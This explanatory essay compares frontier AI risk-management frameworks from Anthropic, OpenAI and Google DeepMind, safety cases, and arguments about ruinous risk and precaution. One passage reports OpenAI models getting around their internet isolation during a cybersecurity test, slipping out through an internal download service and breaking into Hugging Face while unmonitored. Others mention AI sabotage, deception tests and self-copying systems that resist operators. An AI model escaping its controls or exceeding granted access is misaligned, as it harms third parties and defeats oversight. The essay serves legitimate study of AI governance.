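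Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023. When it announced a rewritten version, Anthropic (2026) said the original was meant to address risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. If-then commitments suit that aim because a company can promise to add certain safeguards if a model becomes able to help build a biological weapon, without knowing how many people would try to build one. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It activated this set of safeguards in May 2025.

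### Using a limit on risk to set a limit on capability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state a limit as a probability of a given harm. They consider risk thresholds more principled because people care about harm, and a model's abilities matter only so far as they lead to it. Capability thresholds also lack a common unit, so nobody can tell whether a company's biology threshold is stricter than its hacking threshold. But risk thresholds are much harder to evaluate reliably, because the developer has to estimate the risk each time it checks whether a model is over the limit.

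They therefore recommend that a company define risk thresholds, use them to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it makes decisions about a model.

Suppose, for example, that the company decides a model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a pandemic. Its biologists believe that nearly everyone who tries to grow a certain virus fails at one laboratory step. They estimate that a model able to coach a novice through that step would add about 1 in 10,000, while a model that only recites textbook facts would add almost nothing. The company writes "can coach a novice through this step" into its policy and tests every new model for it. It makes the uncertain estimate once, well before any launch date. If the biologists were five times too pessimistic, the coaching model would still add 2 in 100,000 and exceed the limit, so the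 threshold would not change. If they were twenty times too pessimistic, the threshold would be too strict.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, and that those thresholds should guide decisions more directly if risk estimates become more reliable. Their position is fairly close to that of Campos and colleagues, who also test capabilities as a proxy for risk but keep a numerical risk tolerance throughout. The two groups disagree mainly about how much today's risk estimates can be trusted.

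Developers have mostly adopted the recommended capability thresholds without first stating an acceptable level of risk. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states in its current framework how low a probability of catastrophe its thresholds are meant to ensure. An outsider can argue about whether a model has reached a threshold, but has no figure for checking whether the threshold is in the right place.

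### Anthropic's strong arguments

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. It concerns the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to humanity's existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic defines four thresholds and, for each, the argument that it thinks any frontier developer should be able to make:

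| Threshold | What the AI can do | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 | Even well-funded attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm |
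| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | The AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Neither users, including states, nor insiders will become much more able to cause catastrophe, and the AI is unlikely to cause one by itself |

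In each case the developer needs a "strong argument", and Anthropic suggests what it will probably have to contain. For known weapons, this includes evidence that users cannot reliably jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its restrictions) and precautions against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For sabotage, the argument may at first rest on the AI's limited abilities. As those abilities grow, the argument will need evidence from monitoring, restrictions on what the AI can access inside the company, and tests of whether it tends to deceive people.

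Earlier versions were more specific. They grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and required the matching set for any model that reached a given capability level. Anthropic now considers lists of controls too rigid for future models. It also found the capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution.

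Anthropic recommends the strong arguments for the whole industry but does not promise to meet them unconditionally. It reasons that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace of development. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it commits to delaying its own until it has a strong argument. It also commits to delaying if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider a pause.

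Anthropic publishes the assessment in a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the company describes the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and how well they work. It then analyses the residual risk, which it calls the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". Anthropic commits to assessing this risk in absolute terms and acknowledging when it is significant, even if rival models make the company's own contribution relatively small.

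Anthropic then makes a risk-benefit determination, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks it has found. ISO/IEC 27005 has no such step. Including it describes the developer's choice more honestly, but it also removes the fixed limit on risk, since a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk if the policy sets no maximum.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with competitors' risks. Outside reviewers must examine the report if it covers a model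 past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters to the overall level of risk.

Anthropic expresses its conclusions in words. In a pilot report on sabotage from October 2025, for example, it called the risk very low but not completely negligible. Its policy contains no scale for converting such words into probabilities, so one reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. Both can agree with the report even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand. The New Zealand Government is stricter and expects agencies, in its guidance, to define each category on a risk matrix.

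### OpenAI's tiers and residual risk

OpenAI has two overlapping documents. The older, the *Preparedness Framework*, is its own policy for severe risks and sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI cannot sell a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

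OpenAI's staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

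Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards for its release. By August, when OpenAI first thought Astra might reach this level, it had already decided that the framework no longer fitted its systems. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dates from December 2023.

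The newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI names ISO 42001, the standard for AI management systems, among its influences, and a security manager would recognize much of the vocabulary. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. For weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm.

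But the framework's published limits are tiers of capability. A model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as the minimum a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. OpenAI makes a "holistic" final judgement about a threshold, based on automated tests, experts' attempts to misuse the model and the quality of the tests.

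If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why it thinks so and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. It does not publish a figure for acceptable risk. The same document describes a conventional security programme, certified to ISO 27001, for protecting model weights and customer data. OpenAI therefore uses the ISO method to protect its own information, and uses capability tiers to manage the harm its models might do to others.

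The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar structure. The company defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards, and runs tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one. Before releasing a model that has reached a relevant level, it reviews a safety case, an argument that safeguards have made the risk manageable. It extends these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

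Most steps of the ISO process have a counterpart at each company:

| ISO step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion | Strong argument, plus a weighing of benefits | Capability tiers with safety margins | Critical Capability Levels |
| Analysis | Tests of ability and behaviour for each threat | Tests, expert review, estimates of severity and probability | Early-warning tests |
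| Treatment | Classifiers, access limits, security, monitoring | Safeguards suited to the model's tier and use | Security and deployment safeguards |
| Residual risk | Leftover risk in the Risk Report | Assessment by the Safety Advisory Group | Safety case |
| Acceptance | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Internal governance body |

The developers have kept the order of the process, and a named person or body still accepts the remaining risk. The acceptance criterion has changed most, from a number that a risk must not exceed to a judgement about whether a safety argument is good enough.

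### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Nuclear and aviation operators have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes safety cases, which assess one system, from safety frameworks, which set policy for a whole company. A developer could use a safety case to make its own decision, then give the case to a regulator as proof that it has followed its framework.

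The authors of a safety case start with a main claim and break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. Suppose a developer claims that offering a certain model through its website will not significantly raise the chance of a pandemic. It might divide this into three claims:

- Users cannot get enough help with a dangerous virus through the website. The evidence is that skilled testers spent several weeks trying to get past the safeguards and failed.
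- Nobody can steal the model and remove the safeguards. The evidence is a security audit and a simulated break-in.
- If somebody finds a way past the safeguards, the company will notice and close it before the person can finish. The evidence is a series of drills in which staff had to detect planted attempts.

The authors must also explain why the three claims together are enough. A reviewer might object that a user could get half the answers from this model and half from a rival's, or that real attackers have months to work, while the testers had only weeks. The authors must then find more evidence, strengthen a safeguard or narrow the main claim, for instance by offering the model's biology features only to approved laboratories. Answering such objections is useful even if the release goes ahead unchanged, because the company has to state assumptions that a score would leave unstated.

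Some doubts will remain, and they make up much of the residual risk. The authors can describe each one and explain why they consider it tolerable. They can also try to express it as a number. Suppose reviewers are 95% sure of each of the three claims, and their doubts are independent. They should then be only about 86% sure that all three are true (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). If the yearly chance of a pandemic is 1 in a million when all the claims hold and 1 in 10,000 when any fails, the overall chance is

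0.86 × 0.000001 + 0.14 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000015,

or about 15 in a million. Almost all of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A developer that reported only the 1 in a million would understate its own estimate fifteenfold.

A safety argument depends on the setting as much as on the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires the model to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it cannot yet count on a model's training to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI can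 no longer argue that the model is safe because it is isolated and needs a different argument.

### From ability to likelihood

A capability threshold marks the point where a model could contribute to a harm. The likelihood of that harm also depends on who has access to the model, how many of them want to hurt people and what else they would need. Suppose two companies have models that can coach a novice through the same dangerous laboratory step. One company serves 500 approved laboratories and the other serves 100 million anonymous users. Both models have crossed the same threshold, but the second is likely to be far more dangerous.

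Supporters of thresholds can answer that the threshold only determines when a company needs safeguards, and that restricting access is one of them. Below the threshold, likelihood hardly matters, because if a model cannot help anyone grow a virus, it makes little difference how many people ask. Tests are also more conclusive when they show that a model lacks a dangerous capability than when they suggest it has one. OpenAI notes that some of its evaluations can help rule out a capability, but that a high score does not establish that the model has it.

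Capability thresholds worked better when models were weaker, because a company could put off the question of likelihood while its models were too weak to be dangerous. Now Anthropic can no longer rely on its quick biology tests to show that a model is harmless, and Astra has crossed OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold. Above a threshold, the developer still has to address likelihood, because it must argue that its safeguards keep catastrophic misuse rare. Anthropic's standard for weapons, that people should not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, is a claim about probability even though it contains no figure.

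### Who decides that an argument is strong

An organisation can set a limit on a score in advance, but it can't fix the meaning of "strong argument" to the same degree. At Anthropic, the executives who judge the argument also run a business that benefits from the release, and they judge it when the model exists and its commercial value is clear. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, writing that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be "very different from another's". It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers need to make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

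Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and its threshold for new weapons in May. The July revision resolved an ambiguity by specifying that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays steady. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement and has "proven difficult to operationalize". That is a fair reason to revise a definition, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is clarifying a threshold or loosening it to accommodate its next model.

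A defender of safety arguments could reply that numbers leave just as much discretion, as the choice of percentile did in the ransomware example. Critics can at least see which step of a written argument to attack. Anthropic gives the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees and lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. These are useful checks on bad reasoning, but they don't establish beforehand what result would stop a release. A developer could partly fix this by writing down, before testing starts, which findings would defeat its argument. OpenAI comes close by recording the conditions under which its reasoning might no longer hold, but it does so after it has already judged the risk acceptable.

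### Hazards that nobody listed

Engineers developed safety cases for machines they understood well. The makers of a new airliner know from decades of accidents how wings, engines and pilots fail, and most of the design resembles earlier ones. A new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

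*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) favours drawing more on the methods of those industries. It notes that frontier AI already meets a common definition of a safety-critical system in some uses, since its failure could kill people or destroy a great deal of property. Its worked example starts from two hazardous events, a model with weapons-related capabilities and a model that hides its real aims, and shows how a safety case might address each. This approach helps with a hazard once someone has identified it.

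Even a well-understood machine can have a misleading safety case. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than thirty years, and they treated the work largely as documentation. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and readers of a long, orderly document may believe that somebody has checked everything.

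AI developers have already met hazards that their tests did not cover. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI gave some of its staff a model trained for long tasks, it saw new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used what it had seen to build new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited use. The same month, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got out through an internal service for downloading software, which agents that were supposed to be separate also used to exchange messages. OpenAI was not monitoring the main model involved. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model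 could do.

Any assessment method can miss a hazard. An event tree, for example, has no branch for a route that nobody thought of. The usual remedy is to add protections that work against many kinds of failure, such as isolation and monitoring, and to widen a model's use gradually so that problems appear while they are small. OpenAI's experience with the long-task model supports this remedy but is less reassuring about catastrophes, because the remedy works only if a small failure comes first and somebody notices it.

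### Twelve frameworks, graded

Few companies search systematically for unknown hazards, according to *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025). The study graded the text of the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

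The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 52%. Companies could therefore fix much of the shortfall with methods that some competitor already uses, but nearly half of what the criteria cover appears in no framework. Besides the neglect of unknown risks, another gap was that almost no company defined a quantitative risk tolerance or specified a capability threshold at which it would pause development.

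The grades measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. They also reflect a view about what good risk management is. Murray, Campos and Papadatos, who co-wrote the study, also worked on the proposals for numerical tolerances and measured risk, so a company that deliberately relies on safety arguments loses marks for leaving out a number it does not think anyone can supply. That explains some of the low scores, but not the missing pause thresholds, since a company can name a capability at which it would stop without estimating any probability. Anthropic and OpenAI have both issued new documents since the study, and neither has added a numerical limit on the chance of catastrophe.

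## The case against expected-loss decisions where the harm is ruinous

A numerical limit on the chance of catastrophe would not satisfy some critics. They hold that when harm is irreversible and reaches a whole society, a developer should not decide by expected loss, even if it knows the probability and size of the loss exactly. Expected loss is an average, and these critics doubt that an average is a good guide to an event that can happen only once.

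### Losses that end the game

A company that loses $1 million in one year out of ten can budget $100,000 a year for this, because over enough years the losses average out. A gambler who goes broke has no later rounds in which to recover. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet that doubles the stake nine times in ten and otherwise loses all of it. Each round multiplies the stake by 1.8 on average, so by expected value the gambler should always play again. After 20 rounds the average result is about 127,000 times the original stake, but the chance of being broke is 88%. The average is so high because the few gamblers who never lose win enormous sums.

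Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, use the term ruin for a loss from which there is no recovery. For a gambler this is an empty purse, and for a species it is extinction. They argue that small risks of ruin which look reasonable one at a time add up to near-certainty if people keep taking them. Suppose that each deployment of a frontier model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining society, and that the deployments are independent. The chance of at least one ruin in 1,000 deployments is

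1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. After 10,000 deployments it is 63%. Twenty companies that each released five models a year would reach the first thousand in ten years. A risk owner who signs for one deployment at a time would see only the 1 in 10,000, and nobody would ever sign for the 9.5%.

The total risk over many deployments depends on the assumptions. If a single hidden fact about the technology makes either every deployment ruinous or none of them, the chance of ruin over 1,000 deployments is still 1 in 10,000, the same as for one. If developers halve the risk with each deployment, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000. Repeated exposure therefore leads to near-certain ruin only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. With AI it may well not, since each new model is usually more capable than the last. But someone who decides by probabilities can account for this by setting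 a risk limit for the whole series of deployments.

Taleb and colleagues' case for rejecting expected loss altogether depends on how large they take the harm to be. They point out that losing everything is far more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth, because the survivors of a smaller disaster can rebuild. They then go further and measure harm by how long it lasts. On that measure extinction is infinitely harmful because it is permanent, and any chance of it would outweigh every finite benefit.

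The point about rebuilding is convincing, but if ruin is infinitely bad, a one in two chance of it has the same infinite expected loss as a one in a trillion chance, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer the smaller chance. A limit on the total chance of ruin, which no benefit could raise, would avoid this problem and keep most of what is persuasive in the argument.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that past evidence is a poor guide to ruinous risks. A security team can correct its ratings after an incident, but nobody would be left to correct them after ruin. A stable record can mislead even when the harm falls short of ruin. Before the 2008 financial crash, two decades of stable figures had reassured people who relied on historical data. Taleb and colleagues therefore think doubts about a model of the world should make people more cautious, because greater uncertainty widens the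 range of outcomes in both directions and only the bad outcomes can be ruinous.

They apply this argument only to harm that can spread through a whole system. They would let governments weigh the costs and benefits of small-scale nuclear power, because engineers have studied its accidents closely and the damage stays local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed beyond anyone's control. By this standard, ordinary risk management is enough for a data leak. A pandemic that kills a million people is terrible but not ruinous, although an engineered virus could kill more. An AI system that copies itself from network to network and resists its operators comes closer to meeting the standard for ruin.

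### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, reached a similar conclusion using the standard tools of cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much a society should give up now to protect itself against a disastrous future. His example is global warming, but his list of comparable nightmares includes "runaway computer systems". The argument has four steps:

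1. Future consumption, meaning what people will have to live on after any damage, is uncertain. Suppose its growth follows a bell curve and everyone knows how wide the curve is. Extreme losses are then so improbable that they hardly affect the calculation.
2. In reality people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and it may be greater than they think. Allowing for this gives the prediction a fat tail, which means that the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks only slowly as the outcomes get worse. With ten observations, for example, the chance of a loss five standard deviations from the centre rises from about 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 3,700.
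3. People are risk-averse, so an extra dollar is worth more to them when they are poor. In the formula economists commonly use, with a typical degree of risk aversion, halving someone's consumption makes the next dollar worth four times as much. As consumption approaches zero, this value rises without limit.
4. The calculation multiplies the probability of each loss by the value of an extra dollar after it, then adds up the results. If y is the size of the loss on a logarithmic scale, the probability shrinks roughly like 1/yⁿ, where n grows with the number of observations, while the value of the dollar grows like e²ʸ. For any finite n, the second eventually outruns the first. The total is infinite.

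Taken literally, Weitzman's dismal theorem implies that society should give up an unlimited amount of consumption today for one guaranteed unit in the future. More data makes the tail of the probability distribution thinner, but no finite amount changes this result.

No society would really pay an unlimited amount, so he puts a floor under consumption to keep the answer finite. The floor depends on a number, λ, that expresses how highly a society values its own survival. A person who would give up 1% of their consumption to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying has a λ of about 100, which is roughly what studies of individuals find. For a whole civilisation λ should be much higher, but nobody knows how much. In his model, with the same degree of risk aversion, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a catastrophe of probability p is

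pλ / (1 + pλ).

For a catastrophe with a probability of 0.5%, the share is 33% if λ is 100, 83% if λ is 1,000 and 98% if λ is 10,000. Two analysts who agree on the probability could therefore recommend very different sacrifices because they bound the worst case differently.

### When the tail really dominates

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, thought the theorem applied much less widely than Weitzman suggested. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) explains that the theorem holds only if the harm from falling consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and if the tail is very fat compared with people's aversion to risk.

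He shows this with a simpler model, in which a number k sets the fatness of the tail, and a lower k means a fatter tail. The total stays finite as long as risk aversion is less than k + 1. If k is 3, the dismal result requires risk aversion of at least 4. Economists normally find lower values, and Weitzman himself uses 2.

Nordhaus then estimated k from economic history, using ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. For falls of more than about 15%, k was 4.2. For the few that exceeded 70%, it was about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, and neither tail is fat enough. These results are less reassuring about a worldwide catastrophe, because every country in his data survived and had neighbours that could trade with it or send aid.

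He also suggests a practical test of whether extreme events dominate a decision. Suppose a city considers only earthquakes that happen at least once a century and bans building within 100 metres of a fault line. It then repeats the analysis with thousand-year earthquakes, and again with ten-thousand-year ones. If the safe distance hardly changes, the rarer earthquakes don't matter much. If it settles at a larger figure, they matter but the city can still plan. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best distance, which is the case the theorem describes. An AI developer could likewise add rarer and worse scenarios to its assessment and check whether the decision to release keeps changing.

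Nordhaus adds that the theorem does not include a decision. If the expected loss from asteroids were unlimited but nobody could deflect the largest ones, those asteroids would be no reason to choose one policy over another. Similarly, an enormous expected loss from AI does not by itself show how much one company would reduce that loss by withholding one model.

Weitzman answered an earlier version of these objections in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that the infinity is easy to remove by changing the formula for human welfare or cutting off the tail, but the amount worth paying to avoid catastrophe would then depend on exactly how the analyst removed it. He still wanted economists to use cost-benefit analysis, but to try many different assumptions about extreme outcomes and tell politicians plainly when the results differed.

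Nordhaus's argument about infinite expected loss is more convincing than Weitzman's, at least for the climate. But the weaker claim in Weitzman's reply still holds, and it is enough to cause problems for a risk acceptance criterion based on expected loss. If the possible losses include the end of civilisation, a developer may be able to move its estimate of expected loss across the acceptance limit by changing an assumption that nobody can check.

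### What a framework would have to answer

Both economists assume that the analyst has thought of the catastrophe. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers plan for the dangers they can describe and implicitly treat the rest as negligible. They reviewed versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, but the views are their own.

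They compare frontier development to walking through a minefield. The walker has to avoid the mines that a detector can find, improve the detector, and somehow avoid the mines that it still misses. In their view, the frameworks do best at the first of these tasks and almost entirely neglect the last. They say a framework should try to answer four questions:

- What is the chance that the developer fails to anticipate a dangerous capability?
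- What is the chance that it fails to detect one that the model already has?
- What is the chance that it cannot provide adequate safeguards?
- How much risk remains after it has applied all the safeguards available?

Collman and colleagues give persuasion as one example. Anthropic acknowledged in its March 2025 policy that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. The same policy called for a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues would accept an argument that the risk from persuasion was below some stated percentage. They do not accept poor understanding as a reason to leave it out, since a risk that nobody understands could be large.

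Newer policies have resolved two of these complaints. OpenAI no longer treats test results as the upper limit of what a model can do, and Anthropic now weighs risks against benefits. But neither company's framework gives a figure for the chance that it has missed a danger altogether.

Collman and colleagues' remedy is for each developer to publish its estimates of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the error rates of its tests and the residual risk it would accept, even if every figure is a guess. They want a developer to stop if the risk exceeds the expected benefit, which is a cost-benefit rule of the kind Taleb and colleagues reject for ruin. Both groups put the burden of proof on the developer, who must account for unknown dangers before going ahead. Collman and colleagues also expect that an honest total would be far too high to justify continuing. But a more optimistic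 developer could publish reassuring figures for all four, and outsiders would then know where the disagreement lay but be unable to settle it.

### Prohibition, minimax and robust choices

The simplest alternative to deciding by expected loss is precautionary prohibition. If a model might plausibly cause ruin, the developer may not release it until there is near-certainty that it won't, whatever the benefit. Taleb and colleagues also allow the developer to change the action so that ruin is no longer possible. For instance, a company might keep a model on an isolated network if it could show that the isolation held.

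Another rule, minimax, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Writers who count gains instead of losses call it maximin. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either earn you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either earn you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Under minimax you choose B, without estimating any probabilities. But if you knew the chance of getting shot was one in ten million, A might be the better choice, so following minimax means ignoring useful information when a good estimate exists.

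Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet three conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls: the person choosing has no reliable information about probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and can hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options.

Robust decision making also does not rely on a single set of probabilities, but it considers more than the worst case. Analysts test each option in many scenarios, often thousands in a computer model, and look for an option that performs acceptably in as many as possible. They then study the scenarios in which that option fails and try to improve it.

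The rules can lead to different decisions from the same figures. In this invented example, a developer has a model that could speed up medical research but could also help someone make a weapon. The figures are deaths over the next few years:

| Option | Safeguards work | Safeguards fail | Safeguards work and a natural pandemic strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
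| Release to approved laboratories | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| No release | 100,000 | 100,000 | 700,000 |

Suppose the second and third scenarios each have a probability of 1%. The expected number of deaths is 11,000 with release to everyone, 22,100 with release to laboratories and 106,000 with no release, so a developer who minimises expected loss releases the model to everyone. A developer using minimax releases it only to laboratories, because that option's worst outcome, 200,000 deaths, is the smallest of the three. A developer using robust decision making makes the same choice if it considers up to 250,000 deaths acceptable, since only that option stays within the limit in every scenario.

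If we add a scenario in which someone steals the model from a laboratory and uses it to kill a million people, the worst outcome of the laboratory option becomes a million deaths. An analyst using minimax would then switch to no release, however unlikely the theft. An analyst using robust decision making would instead notice that the laboratory option fails only through theft, and would test a version with better security.

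This ability to improve the options is the main attraction of robust decision making, but the method is less helpful when the harm is ruinous. If an option does well in 990 scenarios out of 1,000 and civilisation ends in the other ten, the count doesn't show whether the option is safe unless somebody can judge how likely those ten are. An analyst can also change the count by adding more scenarios of one kind.

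### When holding back is dangerous too

In the invented example, refusing to release the model leads to 700,000 deaths if a natural pandemic strikes. A regulator who forbids anything that might lead to mass death would have to forbid all three options. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002) makes this objection, arguing that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no directions at all". New drugs and new power stations carry risks, but so does doing without them. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice the harm a new product might do more readily than the benefits lost by forbidding it.

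Taleb and colleagues reply that they would apply precaution only to ruin. A person who crosses the road carelessly may die, but the accident does not spread to other people who cross roads. By the same reasoning, a natural pandemic that killed 700,000 people would not count against a prohibition, because humanity would recover from it. The reply works whenever only one of the options risks ruin.

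A ban on ruinous risks works less well if delay could be ruinous too. A supporter of faster AI development might argue that advanced AI will be the only defence against a future engineered virus that would otherwise destroy civilisation. Anthropic gives a related reason for not promising to stop on its own, which is that the least careful developers would then set the pace. If either argument is right, the ban rules out both developing advanced AI and delaying it.

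Taleb and colleagues would answer that removing the source of a danger is usually safer than adding a new technology to counter it, because the new technology can bring systemic risks of its own. For example, when supporters of genetically modified crops argue that the crops could prevent famine, Taleb and colleagues reply that better farming policy could feed people without the risk. This presumption is reasonable for a government, which can stop every developer in its territory and negotiate with other governments. It helps a single company much less, because a company cannot remove its rivals.

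In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2019) calls the maximin rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive in some circumstances, such as when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes or when very bad outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones. Even then, he worries about rules that prevent "miracles", outcomes as good as the worst cases are bad. The prospect of such outcomes makes Gardiner's second condition hard to meet for AI, since many people care a great deal about the cures and wealth they hope it will bring. Some economists have tried to model how large a risk of extinction such benefits could justify.

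### Very small chances of very large harms

Nordhaus tests the idea of unlimited loss with a hypothetical asteroid that threatens extinction and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. If extinction is infinitely bad, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10 billion or far smaller. He finds this unrealistic because societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be prohibitively expensive. He suggests treating the loss as extremely large but finite.

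Treating ruin as a finite loss reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose a critic says that a new spreadsheet assistant has a one in a million chance of leading to human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, which probably outweighs any benefit to the assistant's users. If the critic also counts people who might live in future centuries, the figure could be in the millions. A defender could reply that the assistant has a two in a million chance of preventing extinction, and the same arithmetic would favour its release. Neither has any evidence, but their made-up probabilities would outweigh everything people know about the product.

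This difficulty affects expected loss as much as it affects minimax and prohibition, which react to any disaster on the list, so it is not a reason to prefer expected loss. Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off would avoid it, but Weitzman objects that setting a small and imprecise probability to exactly zero is arbitrary. A cut-off for single deployments also fails to account for repeated exposure. If every developer ignored risks of ruin up to 1 in 10,000, a thousand independent deployments at that level would still produce the 9.5% chance of ruin.

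### Which disasters are credible

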